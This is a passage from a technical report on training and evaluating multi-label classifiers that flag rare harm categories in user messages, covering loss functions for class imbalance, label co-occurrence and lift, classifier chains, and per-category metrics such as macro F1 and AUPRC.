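Asymmetric loss also weakens the correction for negatives with very high scores. At a score of 0.98, the correction is 0.34 instead of 0.98. This helps when annotators missed a real threat, but it also slows the correction of confident false alarms, which are a serious problem in a monitor for rare harms. Developers should therefore check the highest-scoring negatives by hand before relying on this loss.

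Ben-Baruch and colleagues compared loss functions on MS-COCO, a standard set of labelled photographs. They report a mean average precision of 84.0% with cross-entropy, 85.1% with focal loss and 86.6% with asymmetric loss. These gains are modest, and MS-COCO is much less imbalanced than data on harm categories.

Wu and colleagues combine their resampling weight with another way of softening negatives. With *z* for the logit, their distribution-balanced loss for one category is:

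$$L = r\Big[\,y\log\!\big(1+e^{-(z-\nu)}\big)+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}(1-y)\log\!\big(1+e^{\lambda(z-\nu)}\big)\Big]$$

The constant ν depends on how rare the category is, and λ controls how quickly negatives lose influence once their logit falls below ν. With λ = 2 and a category at 0.67%, the easy negative from the table would cause a correction of about 0.007 before the weight *r* is applied. In the experiment with 80 kinds of object, this part of the loss raised the score for rare classes from 45.3 to 49.5.

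### Logit adjustment

Menon and colleagues propose correcting the logits directly for how common each class is. Their method is for classifiers that pick a single label. If *f* is the logit for class *y* and π is that class's share of the training data, the classifier picks the class with the highest value of:

$$f_y-\tau\log\pi_y$$

With τ = 1, the classifier would choose threatening hate (0.67%) over sexual content (25.53%) even if the logit for threatening hate were up to 3.6 lower. Developers can apply the adjustment after training or build it into the loss.

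Adjusting logits for category frequency helps much less in a multi-label monitor, where categories don't compete. For a category with 0.67% positives, the adjustment adds 5 to that category's logit for every text, so a score of 0.05 becomes 0.89. The texts stay in the same order, so lowering the threshold instead would flag the same ones. Building the offset into the training loss is nearly the same as initializing the classifier head's bias at −5.

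The method also assumes that positive examples in training resemble those in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions this assumption for classes with few examples. If all 40 training examples are explicit threats, no offset will enable the model to recognise veiled ones.

### Comparisons on long-tailed text

The most relevant comparison of these losses on text comes from Huang, Giledereli and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Methods for Multi-label Text Classification with Long-Tailed Class Distribution*. They used 10,788 Reuters news stories with 90 topic labels, and about 225,000 biomedical articles from PubMed with 18,211 labels. The table gives F1 in percent, pooled over the labels in each group:

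| Method | Reuters, 35 or more examples | Reuters, 8 or fewer | PubMed, 15 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 89.9 | 22.5 | 6.9 |
| Cross-entropy | 91.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Focal loss | 91.8 | 27.4 | 8.6 |
| Focal loss with class-balanced weights | 91.6 | 23.1 | 9.9 |
| Class-balanced weights and softened negatives | 92.5 | 46.3 | 24.2 |
| Distribution-balanced loss | 92.1 | 48.9 | 24.2 |

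The choice of loss function barely affects common labels but greatly affects rare ones. The network trained with cross-entropy never assigned a rare label correctly, while a support vector machine, an older method that trains a separate classifier for each label, assigned some correctly.

Most of the gain seems to come from softening the negatives. Adding it to class-balanced weights doubled F1 for rare Reuters labels, from 23.1 to 46.3. Then replacing those weights with weights that account for co-occurrence added only 2.6 points on Reuters and nothing on PubMed.

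Gains may well be smaller in a harm monitor. F1 depends on the threshold, so a model can have an F1 of zero even if it ranks the true cases highest, and some of the improvement may reflect higher output scores rather than better ranking. The rare Reuters labels probably have fewer than 100 positive test examples in total. They also include topics such as nickel, which a classifier can often recognise from a single word, whereas threats are rarely that easy to recognise.

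Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2023), in *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem*, worked with categories closer to those of a harm monitor. They trained several standard models to assign up to 36 warnings, such as suicide, racism and child abuse, using a dataset of a million works of fan fiction. The models reached an F1 of only about 50% and did poorly on rare warnings, especially those for discrimination. Rarity is only part of the difficulty, because the documents are also long and the labels come from the fiction writers' own tags.

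### Six strategies on five safety classifiers

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, compared strategies on actual safety classifiers. Their data consists of 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses, 3.66% of them harmful. For each of five classifiers, they tried standard cross-entropy, weighted loss, oversampling, undersampling, weighted oversampling and focal loss. They chose the strategy with the highest recall on validation data, using F1 to decide between strategies within 0.02 of each other. The chosen versions had these results on the test set:

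| Classifier | Chosen strategy | AUPRC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | Standard cross-entropy | 0.683 | 0.644 | 0.755 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | Oversampling | 0.646 | 0.613 | 0.751 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Weighted loss | 0.885 | 0.749 | 0.876 |
| WildGuard | Oversampling | 0.685 | 0.576 | 0.759 |
| LAYA | Focal loss | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.715 |

No strategy was best in every case, and for DeBERTa none of the remedies beat standard training. Llama Guard, trained with weighted loss, has the highest scores, but this doesn't show that weighted loss is the best strategy. Llama Guard is a different and much larger model than most of the others, and Mishra and colleagues don't report how it performed with the five strategies they rejected.

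Some of the choices may also be due to chance. The validation set contains roughly 190 harmful pairs, so a measured recall of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03, more than the 0.02 margin for a tie. Choosing by recall may also favour strategies that simply raise all the scores.

The task is easier than training for a rare category because it has only one label and the training data includes about 1,100 harmful pairs. If a category made up only 0.03% of the pairs, the same amount of data would contain about nine examples of it.

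It makes sense to test a few strategies on the team's own data. Standard cross-entropy with a low starting score is a good baseline, and moderate class weights and asymmetric loss are worth trying against it. The team should compare AUPRC for each category over several training runs, since the differences between strategies may be smaller than the variation between runs.

### What a rare category can borrow from common ones

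None of these methods adds information about the rare category, but in a model with a shared body, other categories can supply some. The body can learn to recognise attacks on a group from thousands of hateful texts, and threats from thousands of violent ones. The head for threatening hate then only has to learn that both features must be present, which may take dozens of examples instead of thousands.

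There is some evidence for this kind of borrowing outside harm detection. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Head Label Help for Long-Tailed Multi-Label Text Classification*, report that their method consistently beat earlier ones on three benchmarks. ("Head label" here means a common label.)

*Learning label-label correlations in Extreme Multi-label Classification via Label Features* (Kharbanda, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) turns each label's name into an extra training text and sets that text's targets according to how often other labels appear with the label. In a harm monitor, the text "threatening hate" might get a target of 1 for hate and 0.6 for violence.

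On a task of recommending related Wikipedia pages, where most labels have five or fewer examples, adding the extra texts with co-occurrence targets raised a precision score that gives rare labels more weight from 13.1 to 24.3. Without those targets, the extra texts raised it only to 16.9. The method may help harm classifiers less, because the name of a harm category looks nothing like a user's message, whereas a page title looks just like the inputs in the Wikipedia task. The quality of the targets is also limited by the quality of the co-occurrence figures used to set them.

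### When a shared sense of harm blurs the categories

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, looked for common structure in how a language model represents different harms. They trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. Each probe's weight vector defines a direction in activation space. In all but one layer, a single shared direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the 55 weight vectors.

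A shared direction is useful for detection, because a category with ten examples can rely on what the model represents about harm in general, but it is much less useful for telling categories apart. For example, the activations for a text about weapons might measure 5 along the shared direction and 2 along a direction specific to weapons. If 95% of each probe's squared length lies along the shared direction, the weapons probe gives 0.975 × 5 + 0.224 × 2 = 5.3, while a data theft probe gives 4.9 from the shared part alone. With a constant of −3, the two scores are 0.91 and 0.87, so the monitor would probably flag the text for both categories.

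The experiment may exaggerate how similar the harms are. Shah and colleagues trained each probe to separate 10 harmful prompts from 10 harmless ones taken from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. They did not train any probe to tell one kind of harm from another. The shared direction could therefore partly reflect how Alpaca prompts differ from harmful ones in style or subject.

The probes also picked up a lot of noise. "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman" were among the highest-scoring words for both weapons and data theft. Average accuracy fell from 90% on similar prompts to 65% on a mixture of harmful prompts and school mathematics problems from other datasets.

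Classifiers other than probes also confuse related categories. In the Reuters experiment, the most common errors with every loss function were between similar or linked labels, such as platinum and gold.

Developers should include other harms among a head's negative examples so that it learns what is specific to its category. A weapons head trained only against harmless texts can succeed by detecting harm in general, but one also trained against texts about data theft and scams has to learn what distinguishes weapons. These negatives need to be labeled for every category, since a scam text may also discuss weapons.

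Developers can also separate detecting harm from categorizing it. One score estimates whether a text is harmful, and the category heads train only on harmful texts, where the imbalance is much smaller. In OpenAI's random sample, threatening hate made up 0.03% of all texts but about 0.9% of the harmful ones. Like the first stage of a cascade, the general score needs a low threshold.

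## Whether co-occurrence in the training data can be trusted

Some remedies for rare categories depend on how often harms occur together in the labelled data. Kharbanda and colleagues, for example, turn co-occurrence counts directly into training targets. This makes sense if the counts reflect what people write to an AI system, but in a harm dataset they may mostly reflect how the developers collected and labelled the texts.

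### Lift

Two categories co-occur when both apply to the same text. Some co-occurrence happens by chance, especially between common categories. Lift compares the actual amount with what chance alone would produce:

$$\text{lift}(A,B)=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}=\frac{n_{AB}\,N}{n_A\,n_B}$$

Here *N* is the number of texts, and the *n* values are the numbers of texts with A, with B and with both.

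Suppose one million texts include 10,000 with harassment and 1,000 with self-harm. Harassment appears in 1% of the texts, so if the two harms are unrelated, it should also appear in about 1% of the self-harm texts, or 10 of them. If people find 10 texts with both harms, the lift is 1. If they find 50, the lift is 5, and if they find two, it is 0.2.

Even a very high lift doesn't make one harm good evidence of another. Suppose a rare harm appears in 0.03% of traffic, a companion harm appears in 0.5%, and the lift between them is 80. The companion appears in 40% of the texts that contain the rare harm, but the rare harm appears in only 2.4% of the texts that contain the companion. If a monitor flagged the rare harm whenever it detected the companion, about 98% of those flags would be wrong.

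### Dependence before and after reading the text

Labels can depend on each other in two ways. Marginal dependence means that they go together, or avoid each other, across all texts, so their lift differs from 1. Conditional dependence means that one label still carries information about the other after someone has read the text *x*:

$$P(A,B\mid x)\neq P(A\mid x)\,P(B\mid x)$$

Hate and threats are probably marginally dependent in most traffic. But they are not conditionally dependent given a text that plainly threatens to burn down a mosque, because a reader can recognise the threat without knowing whether someone else labelled the text as hateful.

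When a text is ambiguous, however, knowing that one label applies can make another less likely. "It all ends tonight" could express suicidal intent, threaten another person or announce a resignation. If an annotator who knows the context labels it as self-harm, a threat becomes less likely, although the text hasn't changed. Kharbanda and colleagues give the example of a search for "Jaguar", where learning that the user meant the animal makes results about cars less relevant.

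Labels can also be conditionally dependent without being marginally dependent. Suppose two labels always agree on half of the texts and always disagree on the other half, and each applies 50% of the time in both halves. The agreements and disagreements cancel out, so the lift is 1, even though one label determines the other for any given text.

### Whether a monitor needs to model dependence

The answer depends on how the developers measure success. Per-label error, also called Hamming loss, is the share of individual yes/no decisions that are wrong. Exact match counts a text as correct only if every one of its labels is right. Take an ambiguous text with these possible labels:

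| Correct labels | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Self-harm only | 30% |
| Self-harm and graphic violence | 30% |

Self-harm has a total probability of 60% and graphic violence 30%. Predicting only self-harm minimises per-label error, with an average of 0.7 errors, compared with 0.9 for predicting no harm. But "no harm" is the most likely combination, so it is the best prediction for exact match. A monitor built to maximise exact match would therefore let through a text that is 60% likely to involve self-harm.

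Exact match and per-label error favour the same prediction when the labels are conditionally independent, or when one combination of labels has a probability of at least 50%. Otherwise, only exact match rewards a model for learning which combinations are likely. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-Aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (Hüllermeier et al., 2022) describes a family of measures with these two as its extremes.

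Developers usually judge a harm monitor by its recall, precision or AUPRC in each category. These measures depend only on how well the monitor estimates each category's own probability. With unlimited data, modelling conditional dependence between categories would not improve them.

With 40 examples of a rare category, marginal dependence can still be useful because the model can reuse features it learned from a common category. This makes its estimates less noisy, but also somewhat biased to the extent that the two categories differ. The benefit depends on whether the categories actually share features in traffic.

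### Classifier chains and label graphs

A classifier chain uses co-occurrence explicitly, by giving each classifier the labels that come earlier in a fixed order. *Bayesian Network Based Label Correlation Analysis For Multi-label Classifier Chain* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with five input numbers and six labels. The first classifier receives the five numbers, the second also receives the first label, and so on up to the sixth, which receives the five numbers and the first five labels.

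Each classifier in a chain is trained with the correct labels for earlier categories but in use receives the chain's own predictions, so one mistake can cause others. Suppose a chain predicts the "violence" label before the "threatening hate" label. For a veiled threat, the second classifier's logit might be −1 without the violence label and 2 with it. If the first classifier predicts violence, the score for threatening hate is 0.88. If it doesn't, the score is 0.27, and the monitor may miss a case that a separate classifier would have caught.

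The original method chose the order of the labels at random, and a later version averages the predictions of several chains with different orders. Wang and colleagues choose the order with conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain one label remains once another is known. They take 0 to mean that the known label fully predicts the other, and 1 to mean that it doesn't help at all. This scale doesn't suit rare harms, because a category with a frequency of 0.03% has an entropy of only 0.004 even when nothing else is known. It would therefore appear almost perfectly predictable from any other label.

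A probabilistic chain compares the probabilities of whole combinations of categories, which keeps it from committing to early mistakes. With 14 categories there are 16,384 combinations, so developers can usually search only some of them.

Other models represent categories as points in a graph and connect those that occur together. In *Global Meets Local*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue that such models may learn false correlations when label counts are small, and may then do worse on data from a different source. They make this argument in a review of earlier work on images and do not test it separately.

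Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism for text in *Causal Invariance and Counterfactual Learning Driven Cooperative Game for Multi-Label Classification*. They argue that a model can mistake a chance association between a common and a rare label for a real connection, and propose learning a causal graph instead. But the target strength of each connection in their graph is a weighted average of how often the two labels co-occur and how similar their meanings are. Training also gives extra weight to matching these targets for connections that involve a rare label, where co-occurrence frequencies are least reliable. They report large improvements on rare labels, but several other new components of their system could explain these.

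### What shared layers learn by themselves

A model can use co-occurrence even without classifier chains or label graphs. Its separate heads usually share a body, which can learn features that represent two harms together.

Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested this on the MS-COCO photographs in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Multi-Label Image Classification via Patching-Based Training*. They trained one network with a shared body for all 80 kinds of object, and a separate network for each kind. Both versions used ordinary binary cross-entropy, which treats the labels independently. They then compared the two versions on pairs of objects that often appear together, such as cars and parking meters.

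The shared network recognised more of the cars in pictures that also contained a parking meter. It also reported more cars in pictures that contained a parking meter but no car. The separate networks made fewer of these mistakes, although they were trained on the same pictures.

The same thing could happen in a harm monitor. If most threats in the training data also contain slurs, the threat head may rely on features the body learned for hate. Recall would then look good on threats with slurs, but the head would raise false alarms on hateful texts without threats and give polite threats low scores. The experiment used photographs, so the size of this effect in harmful text is unknown. The two harms may be harder to separate in text, since a single phrase can express both.

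Xie and colleagues reduce the problem by dividing each picture into patches. The model scores every patch, combines the patch scores with more weight on the highest ones, and adds the result to the score for the whole picture. A patch that shows only a car provides evidence of a car that doesn't depend on its surroundings. The method works with an already trained model, though training on patches as well improves it further.

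A text monitor could score each sentence in the same way and combine the results with the score for the whole text. The monitor would then have to recognise a threat without relying on a slur two paragraphs away. This wouldn't separate harms within one sentence, and it would do little to detect requests that are harmful only when several sentences are read together.

### How choosing the texts changes lift

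Training category heads only on harmful texts reduces the imbalance, but it also completely changes how the categories seem to relate to each other.

Take the million texts from the first example, in which harassment and self-harm have a lift of 1. Together they account for 10,990 texts, since 10 contain both. If those are the only harmful texts and the developers discard everything else, the expected number with both harms becomes:

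$$\frac{10{,}000\times 1{,}000}{10{,}990}\approx 910$$

The actual number is still 10, so the lift falls to 0.011, and two unrelated harms now look almost mutually exclusive. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. It occurs because the new dataset includes only texts with at least one of the harms, so a text without harassment must contain self-harm.

A classifier chain trained on this dataset would learn to predict self-harm whenever harassment is absent, because 100% of the dataset's texts without harassment contain self-harm, compared with 0.1% in traffic. The chain could then raise many false alarms for self-harm, since harmless messages contain no harassment. The effect is weaker with more categories, but it has the same cause.

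Putting harmless texts back raises the lift again, even though the harmful texts stay the same. With 100,000 harmless texts the lift is 0.11, and with all 989,010 it returns to 1. If the developers then add another 989,010 harmless texts from elsewhere, the lift rises to about 2, and the two harms appear to occur together twice as often as they would by chance.

Removing the harmless texts from traffic doesn't change the share of self-harm texts that also contain harassment, which stays at 1%. But it raises the share of all texts that contain harassment from 1% to 91%.

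Active learning can distort even the first share, that of self-harm texts that also contain harassment. Suppose developers search for each harm separately, and each search independently selects 10% of the texts that contain it. A text with only one of the harms has a 10% chance of being selected, but a text with both has a 19% chance because either search can select it. The share then rises from 1% to about 1.9%.

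### Other distortions

The following table starts from the same million texts and makes one change at a time:

| Change | Texts with both harms | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.0 |
| Add 1,000 generated self-harm texts without harassment | 10 | 0.5 |
| Add 1,000 self-harm posts from a forum where half also contain harassment | 510 | 24 |
| Allow only one label per text | 0 | 0 |
| Wrongly add the self-harm label to 1% of harassment texts | 110 | 10 |
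| Receive one text with both harms another 100 times | 110 | 9.9 |

Generated texts tend to reduce lift because developers usually request one harm at a time. OpenAI's self-harm template for GPT-3, for example, didn't ask for a second harm. A developer can ask for a second harm in some requests, but must then choose how often, and the resulting lift only reflects that choice. Taking the labels from the request is also risky, because if the model adds a threat that nobody asked for, the text becomes a negative example for threats.

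When rare cases all come from a single source, a second harm that is common in that source can mislead a classifier, just as the "#" symbol in hateful tweets misled OpenAI's.

Pooling sources can create a correlation that exists in none of them. Suppose 1,000 texts come from an extremist forum where hate and threats each appear in half of the posts, and 9,000 come from ordinary chats where each appears in 1%. If the two harms occur independently within each source, the lift is 1 in both. In the combined dataset, each harm appears in 590 texts and about 251 contain both, so the lift is 7.2. A model trained on this data may learn to recognise the forum instead of either harm.

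Lift also depends on how the categories are defined. When one category contains another, as sexual content contains sexual content involving minors, lift equals 1 divided by the share of texts in the broader category. At the rates in OpenAI's active-learning experiment, lift would be 67 in the random sample and 3.9 in the actively selected one, even though every text in the narrower category also belongs to the broader one in both samples. OpenAI also tried to make its categories as mutually exclusive as possible, which probably lowered lift for pairs of categories that share a boundary.

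Annotators' habits can change lift a lot even when they make few mistakes. In the fifth row of the table, they mislabel 100 texts out of a million, but lift rises tenfold because all 100 are harassment texts. This could happen if annotators who have already found one harm become quicker to tick another. If they stop reading after the first harm, lift falls.

The last row shows how quickly co-occurrence can change. Someone may publish a jailbreak prompt that combines two harms, and hundreds of people may copy it within a week. A model trained on that week's traffic would learn a connection that disappears when the prompt stops working. Developers should remove near-duplicates before counting co-occurrences, and compare the counts across several months.

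### Two rare harms almost never meet

A perfectly representative dataset still contains too little information about most rare pairs. In OpenAI's random sample, 0.03% of texts contained threatening hate and 0.09% contained self-harm. If these harms are independent, the expected number of texts with both in a million is:

$$1{,}000{,}000\times 0.0003\times 0.0009=0.27$$

Finding no co-occurrences is therefore the most likely result, and it would make the lift 0. Finding one would make the lift 3.7, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 21, so the harms could occur together less often than chance would predict, be unrelated or be strongly associated.

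To estimate the lift to within about 20%, the team would need around 100 texts with both harms. If the true lift is 1, they would have to label some 370 million random texts to find that many. Only a very strong connection would show up in a sample of practical size. With a lift of 100, a million texts would contain about 27 with both harms, and 100,000 would contain about three.

Methods that use co-occurrence for rare labels therefore rely on very noisy estimates. If two of a label's five examples also carry another label, the estimated share is 40%, but the true share could be from 5% to 85%. Kharbanda and colleagues acknowledge this problem and set the smallest co-occurrence targets to zero, which they found helpful. This removes many weak connections but keeps chance matches between labels that each have only a few examples.

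### A hint from OpenAI's label counts

Markov and colleagues don't report lift between harm categories, but their published label rates give a rough indication of how much the categories overlap:

| | Random sample | Actively selected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the eight category rates | 3.30% | 54.16% |
| Share of harmful texts | 3.43% | 40.46% |
| Category labels per harmful text | 0.96 | 1.34 |

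Categories appear to overlap much more in the actively selected texts, as one would expect if texts with several harms have more chances of being selected.

However, the random sample shows that the numbers aren't exact. Every harmful text should have at least one label, so the average should be at least 1, but in this sample it is lower. Rounding could explain a gap of about 0.05 percentage points, but the actual gap is 0.13. Perhaps some texts were counted as unsafe without belonging to any of the eight categories, or the two figures come from slightly different sets of texts.

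Much of the overlap in the active sample may also come from the definitions. The three severe subcategories make up 7.36 of the 54.16 percentage points. If each of those labels always came with its broader category, the five broad categories would average 1.16 labels per harmful text, so at most 16% of harmful texts would belong to more than one. This is weak evidence that selection changes co-occurrence in real harm data, and it cannot show which pairs of categories are involved.

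### What modelling dependence has gained

The case for using label relations is strongest when labels have very few examples. In one experiment by Kharbanda and colleagues, a model trained only on the names of Wikipedia pages scored 22.0 on the precision measure that favours rare labels, while a model trained on the real examples scored 13.1. The first model never saw the real examples, but its targets were based on which labels occurred together in them. Page titles that occur together are usually about related subjects, so co-occurrence is more informative there than it would be in a collection of harmful texts from mixed sources.

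Relations can also come from definitions instead of counts. Vaswani, Netrapalli and colleagues (2022), in *All mistakes are not equal*, arrange labels in a tree and penalise a false positive more heavily the further it is from the nearest correct label. In a harm monitor, wrongly adding threatening hate to a violent text would cost less than adding it to a text about fraud. The table shows AUPRC for the fifth of the labels with the most examples and the fifth with the fewest:

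| Dataset | Common labels, standard loss | Common labels, with tree | Rare labels, standard loss | Rare labels, with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages | 0.537 | 0.584 | 0.146 | 0.612 |
| COCO | 0.678 | 0.682 | 0.639 | 0.675 |
| Food201 | 0.574 | 0.593 | 0.121 | 0.138 |
| RCV1 (Reuters news) | 0.897 | 0.901 | 0.337 | 0.357 |
| New York Times articles | 0.886 | 0.612 | 0.203 | 0.459 |
| FSDKaggle (audio) | 0.435 | 0.442 | 0.520 | 0.573 |

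Rare labels improved on all six datasets, and on five of them they improved more than the common labels did. On the New York Times articles, though, the common labels got much worse.

It is less clear that the tree itself caused the gains. Training with a random tree lowered AUPRC by 2.74% on OpenImages and 0.9% on COCO. If these drops are relative to the correct tree, the random one kept most of the 65% improvement on OpenImages, which would suggest that the heavier penalty on false positives mattered more than the relations. If they are relative to standard training, the relations mattered a great deal. When Vaswani and colleagues added the tree to asymmetric loss, AUPRC rose on COCO but fell on OpenImages, both news datasets and the audio dataset.

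A harm monitor would also need a rule for harmless texts, which make up almost all of the traffic and have no correct harm label to measure the distance from. A lighter penalty for confusing neighbouring categories could make related harms harder to tell apart.

### When dependence comes from a weak classifier

Classifier chains often beat separate classifiers in published comparisons. Read and Hollmén (2015), in *Multi-label Classification using Labels as Hidden Nodes*, doubt that this shows real dependence between the labels. They imagine two volunteers sorting photographs, one looking for beaches and the other for cities. If the first volunteer does better after seeing the second one's answers, it is probably because the first isn't very good at recognising beaches.

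They demonstrate this with a small artificial problem. The input is two switches, and the three labels are "at least one is on", "both are on" and "exactly one is on". The last two never occur together, so their lift is 0. But the switches determine all three labels, so anyone who can see the switches can work out each label without knowing the others.

Read and Hollmén used logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. It cannot learn "exactly one is on", because that would require a high score for one switch and a low score for both none and two. Their results were as follows:

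| Method | Individual labels correct | All three labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 83% | 47% |
| Chain with a suitable structure | 100% | 100% |
| Chain with an unsuitable structure | 83% | 47% |
| Separate classifiers with transformed inputs | 100% | 100% |

The suitable chain works because "both are on" gives the classifier information it couldn't compute itself. In the last row, a non-linear transformation of the inputs makes the chain unnecessary. The data is the same in every row, so the apparent need to model dependence came from the classifier.

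This matters for harm monitors because the separate classifiers in many older comparisons were simple linear models. A pretrained language model extracts far more from a text, so adding a chain on top of it should help less. Read and Hollmén also note that newer methods for modelling dependence rarely beat each other by a significant margin, and that separate classifiers might do as well as these methods given enough training data. There may never be enough data for a rare harm, so their argument is more convincing for common categories.

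A team can look for conditional dependence by training a classifier for each category and checking whether their errors are related. For example, if a monitor scores a text 0.3 for harassment and 0.2 for self-harm, the chance of both is 6%, assuming the labels are independent given the text. The team can add up these products over a labelled random sample and compare the total with the number of texts that actually contain both harms. If the total is 40 and reviewers find 44 such texts, a classifier chain has almost no dependence left to learn. If they find 120, either the labels depend on each other given the text or the classifiers miss something in it. The test requires well-calibrated scores.

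### Estimating lift in real traffic

A team that wants to rely on a correlation should first measure it on a random audit sample, drawn from traffic regardless of the texts' scores. If the team samples some texts at a higher rate than others, it has to weight each text by the inverse of its chance of selection. In the example with a million texts, if the team keeps all 10,990 harmful texts and 1% of the harmless ones, the unweighted lift is 0.02. Counting each harmless text 100 times restores the lift to 1.

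Weighted estimates can still be unstable. If one text sampled at 1% contains both harms, it counts 100 times and raises the lift from 1 to about 10. The team should therefore always calculate a confidence interval, resampling whole conversations because messages from the same conversation are not independent.

A sample of reasonable size can be informative about how often a rare harm occurs with a common companion. Suppose 30 of 100,000 random texts contain the rare harm, and 12 of those 30 also contain a companion that appears in 0.5% of traffic. The companion's share is 40%, with an interval of about 23% to 59%, so the lift is 80, with an interval of roughly 45 to 119. The exact lift is uncertain, but the connection is clearly real in that period's traffic. If none of the 30 texts contained the companion, the lift could still be anywhere from 0 to about 23.

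The team should repeat the calculation for each source and each month. A lift that stays high in all of them is more likely to reflect how people write than how the team assembled the data.

### Testing a rare harm without its usual companion

A lift estimate can't show whether the monitor relies on the companion. To find out, the team needs test texts with each harm alone, with both and with neither. Here is what the results might look like for threats that usually come with hate:

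| Test texts | Flagged as threats |
|---|---|
| Threats with hate | 92 of 100 |
| Threats without hate | 55 of 100 |
| Hate without threats | 8 of 100 |
| Neither | 1 of 1,000 |

If 90% of the threats in the main test set also contain hate, overall recall on threats is 88%, and the monitor looks good. If only half of the threats in traffic contain hate, recall there is about 74%. Hateful texts that contain no threat also cause false alarms. If they make up 1% of traffic, they produce 800 false alarms per million texts, compared with 990 from all other non-threatening texts.

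The threats without hate may also be harder for other reasons, such as being less explicit. Annotators can rule this out by editing existing texts. Removing the slur from "I'll break your legs, you filthy [slur]" leaves the threat intact, so the threat score should barely change. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the head relies on the slur. Removing the threat and keeping the slur should bring the threat score close to zero. People need to check that each edited text has the intended labels, and the original texts should not have been in the training data.

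A second check, based on the experiment by Xie and colleagues, is to train a separate model for the rare category and compare it with the shared one. If the shared model has both higher recall and more false alarms when the companion category is present, it has probably learned the co-occurrence. With only a few dozen examples, however, the separate model may be too weak for a useful comparison.

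### Using, ignoring or breaking a correlation

Relations that follow from the definitions are safe to use, since nobody has to estimate them. A strong correlation that persists across sources and months is also reasonable to use, but only to help the model learn or to choose texts to review. As the example with a lift of 80 showed, the companion category alone shouldn't trigger a flag.

For most pairs of rare harms, the team will have too few texts to tell whether the two are correlated. Separate heads are then a more sensible choice than chains or label graphs. The shared body may still learn some co-occurrence, so the tests with and without the companion harm are still worth running for the most serious categories.

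When these tests show that the monitor relies on a correlation between the rare harm and its companion that doesn't hold in traffic, the team should break the correlation by adding training examples of each without the other.

Reweighting the existing data is a poor substitute for new examples. Suppose 180 of 200 threats also contain hate and 20 do not. Each of the 20 must count nine times to give both groups equal influence. The 200 threats then carry only about as much information as 72 equally weighted ones, and the model may memorise the 20. Adding 160 threats without hate would balance the groups without this loss, and the team can create some of them by carefully editing threats it already has.

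Ambiguous texts that contain the rare harm's usual companion may really be more likely to contain the harm. If they are, a monitor trained to disregard the correlation will rank ambiguous texts less accurately. The team should therefore compare the old and new versions of the monitor on the random audit sample as well as on the special test texts. For a grave harm, it may be worth accepting somewhat more false alarms to catch the cases that appear without the usual companion.

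## Measuring performance category by category

Many published scores for monitors combine all categories into one number. That number barely changes when a monitor fails completely on a rare category, so a team comparing two versions could miss the failure. Separate scores for each category solve that problem, but for the rarest harms they often depend on a handful of true cases.

### Scores that combine categories

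Suppose a test set contains 10,000 texts labelled for three categories. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each text has at most one label and that the monitor makes at most one mistake per text.

| Category | True cases | Caught | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 500 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 0.90 |
| Violence | 200 | 170 | 30 | 30 | 0.85 |
| Threatening hate | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

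With *TP* for the cases caught, *FP* for the false alarms and *FN* for the missed cases, the formula for F1 is:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Micro F1 adds up the counts from all categories before applying this formula. The totals are 620 cases caught, 80 false alarms and 90 missed cases, so micro F1 is 0.88. Macro F1 is the average of the three F1 scores in the table, which is 0.58.

Per-label error and exact match are calculated from the same mistakes. The monitor made 170 wrong decisions out of 30,000 and got every label right for 9,830 of the 10,000 texts. The next table compares it with a version that also catches all ten threats and with a monitor that never flags anything.

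| Measure | Misses all 10 threats | Catches all 10 threats | Never flags anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 | 0.879 | 0.887 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Per-label error | 0.57% | 0.53% | 2.37% |
| Exact match | 98.3% | 98.4% | 92.9% |

Only macro F1 shows that the first monitor has a serious problem. Catching 11 more cases of sexual content would raise micro F1 more than catching all ten threats. Per-label error and exact match are even less informative, since a monitor that flags nothing gets 92.9% of the texts exactly right.

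Macro F1 weights every category equally, however few cases it has, so a single text in a rare category can change the score noticeably. Catching one of the ten threats would raise macro F1 from 0.58 to 0.64. If a test set contains no threats and the monitor flags none, F1 for that category is undefined, and the software has to fill in a value such as 0 or 1.

"Macro F1" can also mean an average over the classes "safe" and "unsafe" instead of the harm categories, as it does when Stepanov and Smechov report it for safe/unsafe decisions. If 20 of 1,000 texts are harmful, and a monitor catches ten of them and raises ten false alarms, its F1 is 0.50 for "unsafe" but 0.99 for "safe", which raises its macro F1 to 0.74.

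### Scores that depend on the ranking

An F1 of zero may mean only that the threshold is too high, so the team also has to check how the monitor ranks texts by score.

Three measures can be computed for each category. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen text without the harm. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is roughly the average of the precision at each true case, meaning the share of texts ranked at or above that case that are also true cases. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the share of true cases the monitor catches at a threshold that falsely flags, say, 0.1% of the other texts.

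Suppose two monitors rank the same ten threats among 9,990 other texts. Monitor A puts five threats at the top but ranks 1,000 other texts above the remaining five. Monitor B ranks 100 other texts above all ten threats.

| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.05 |
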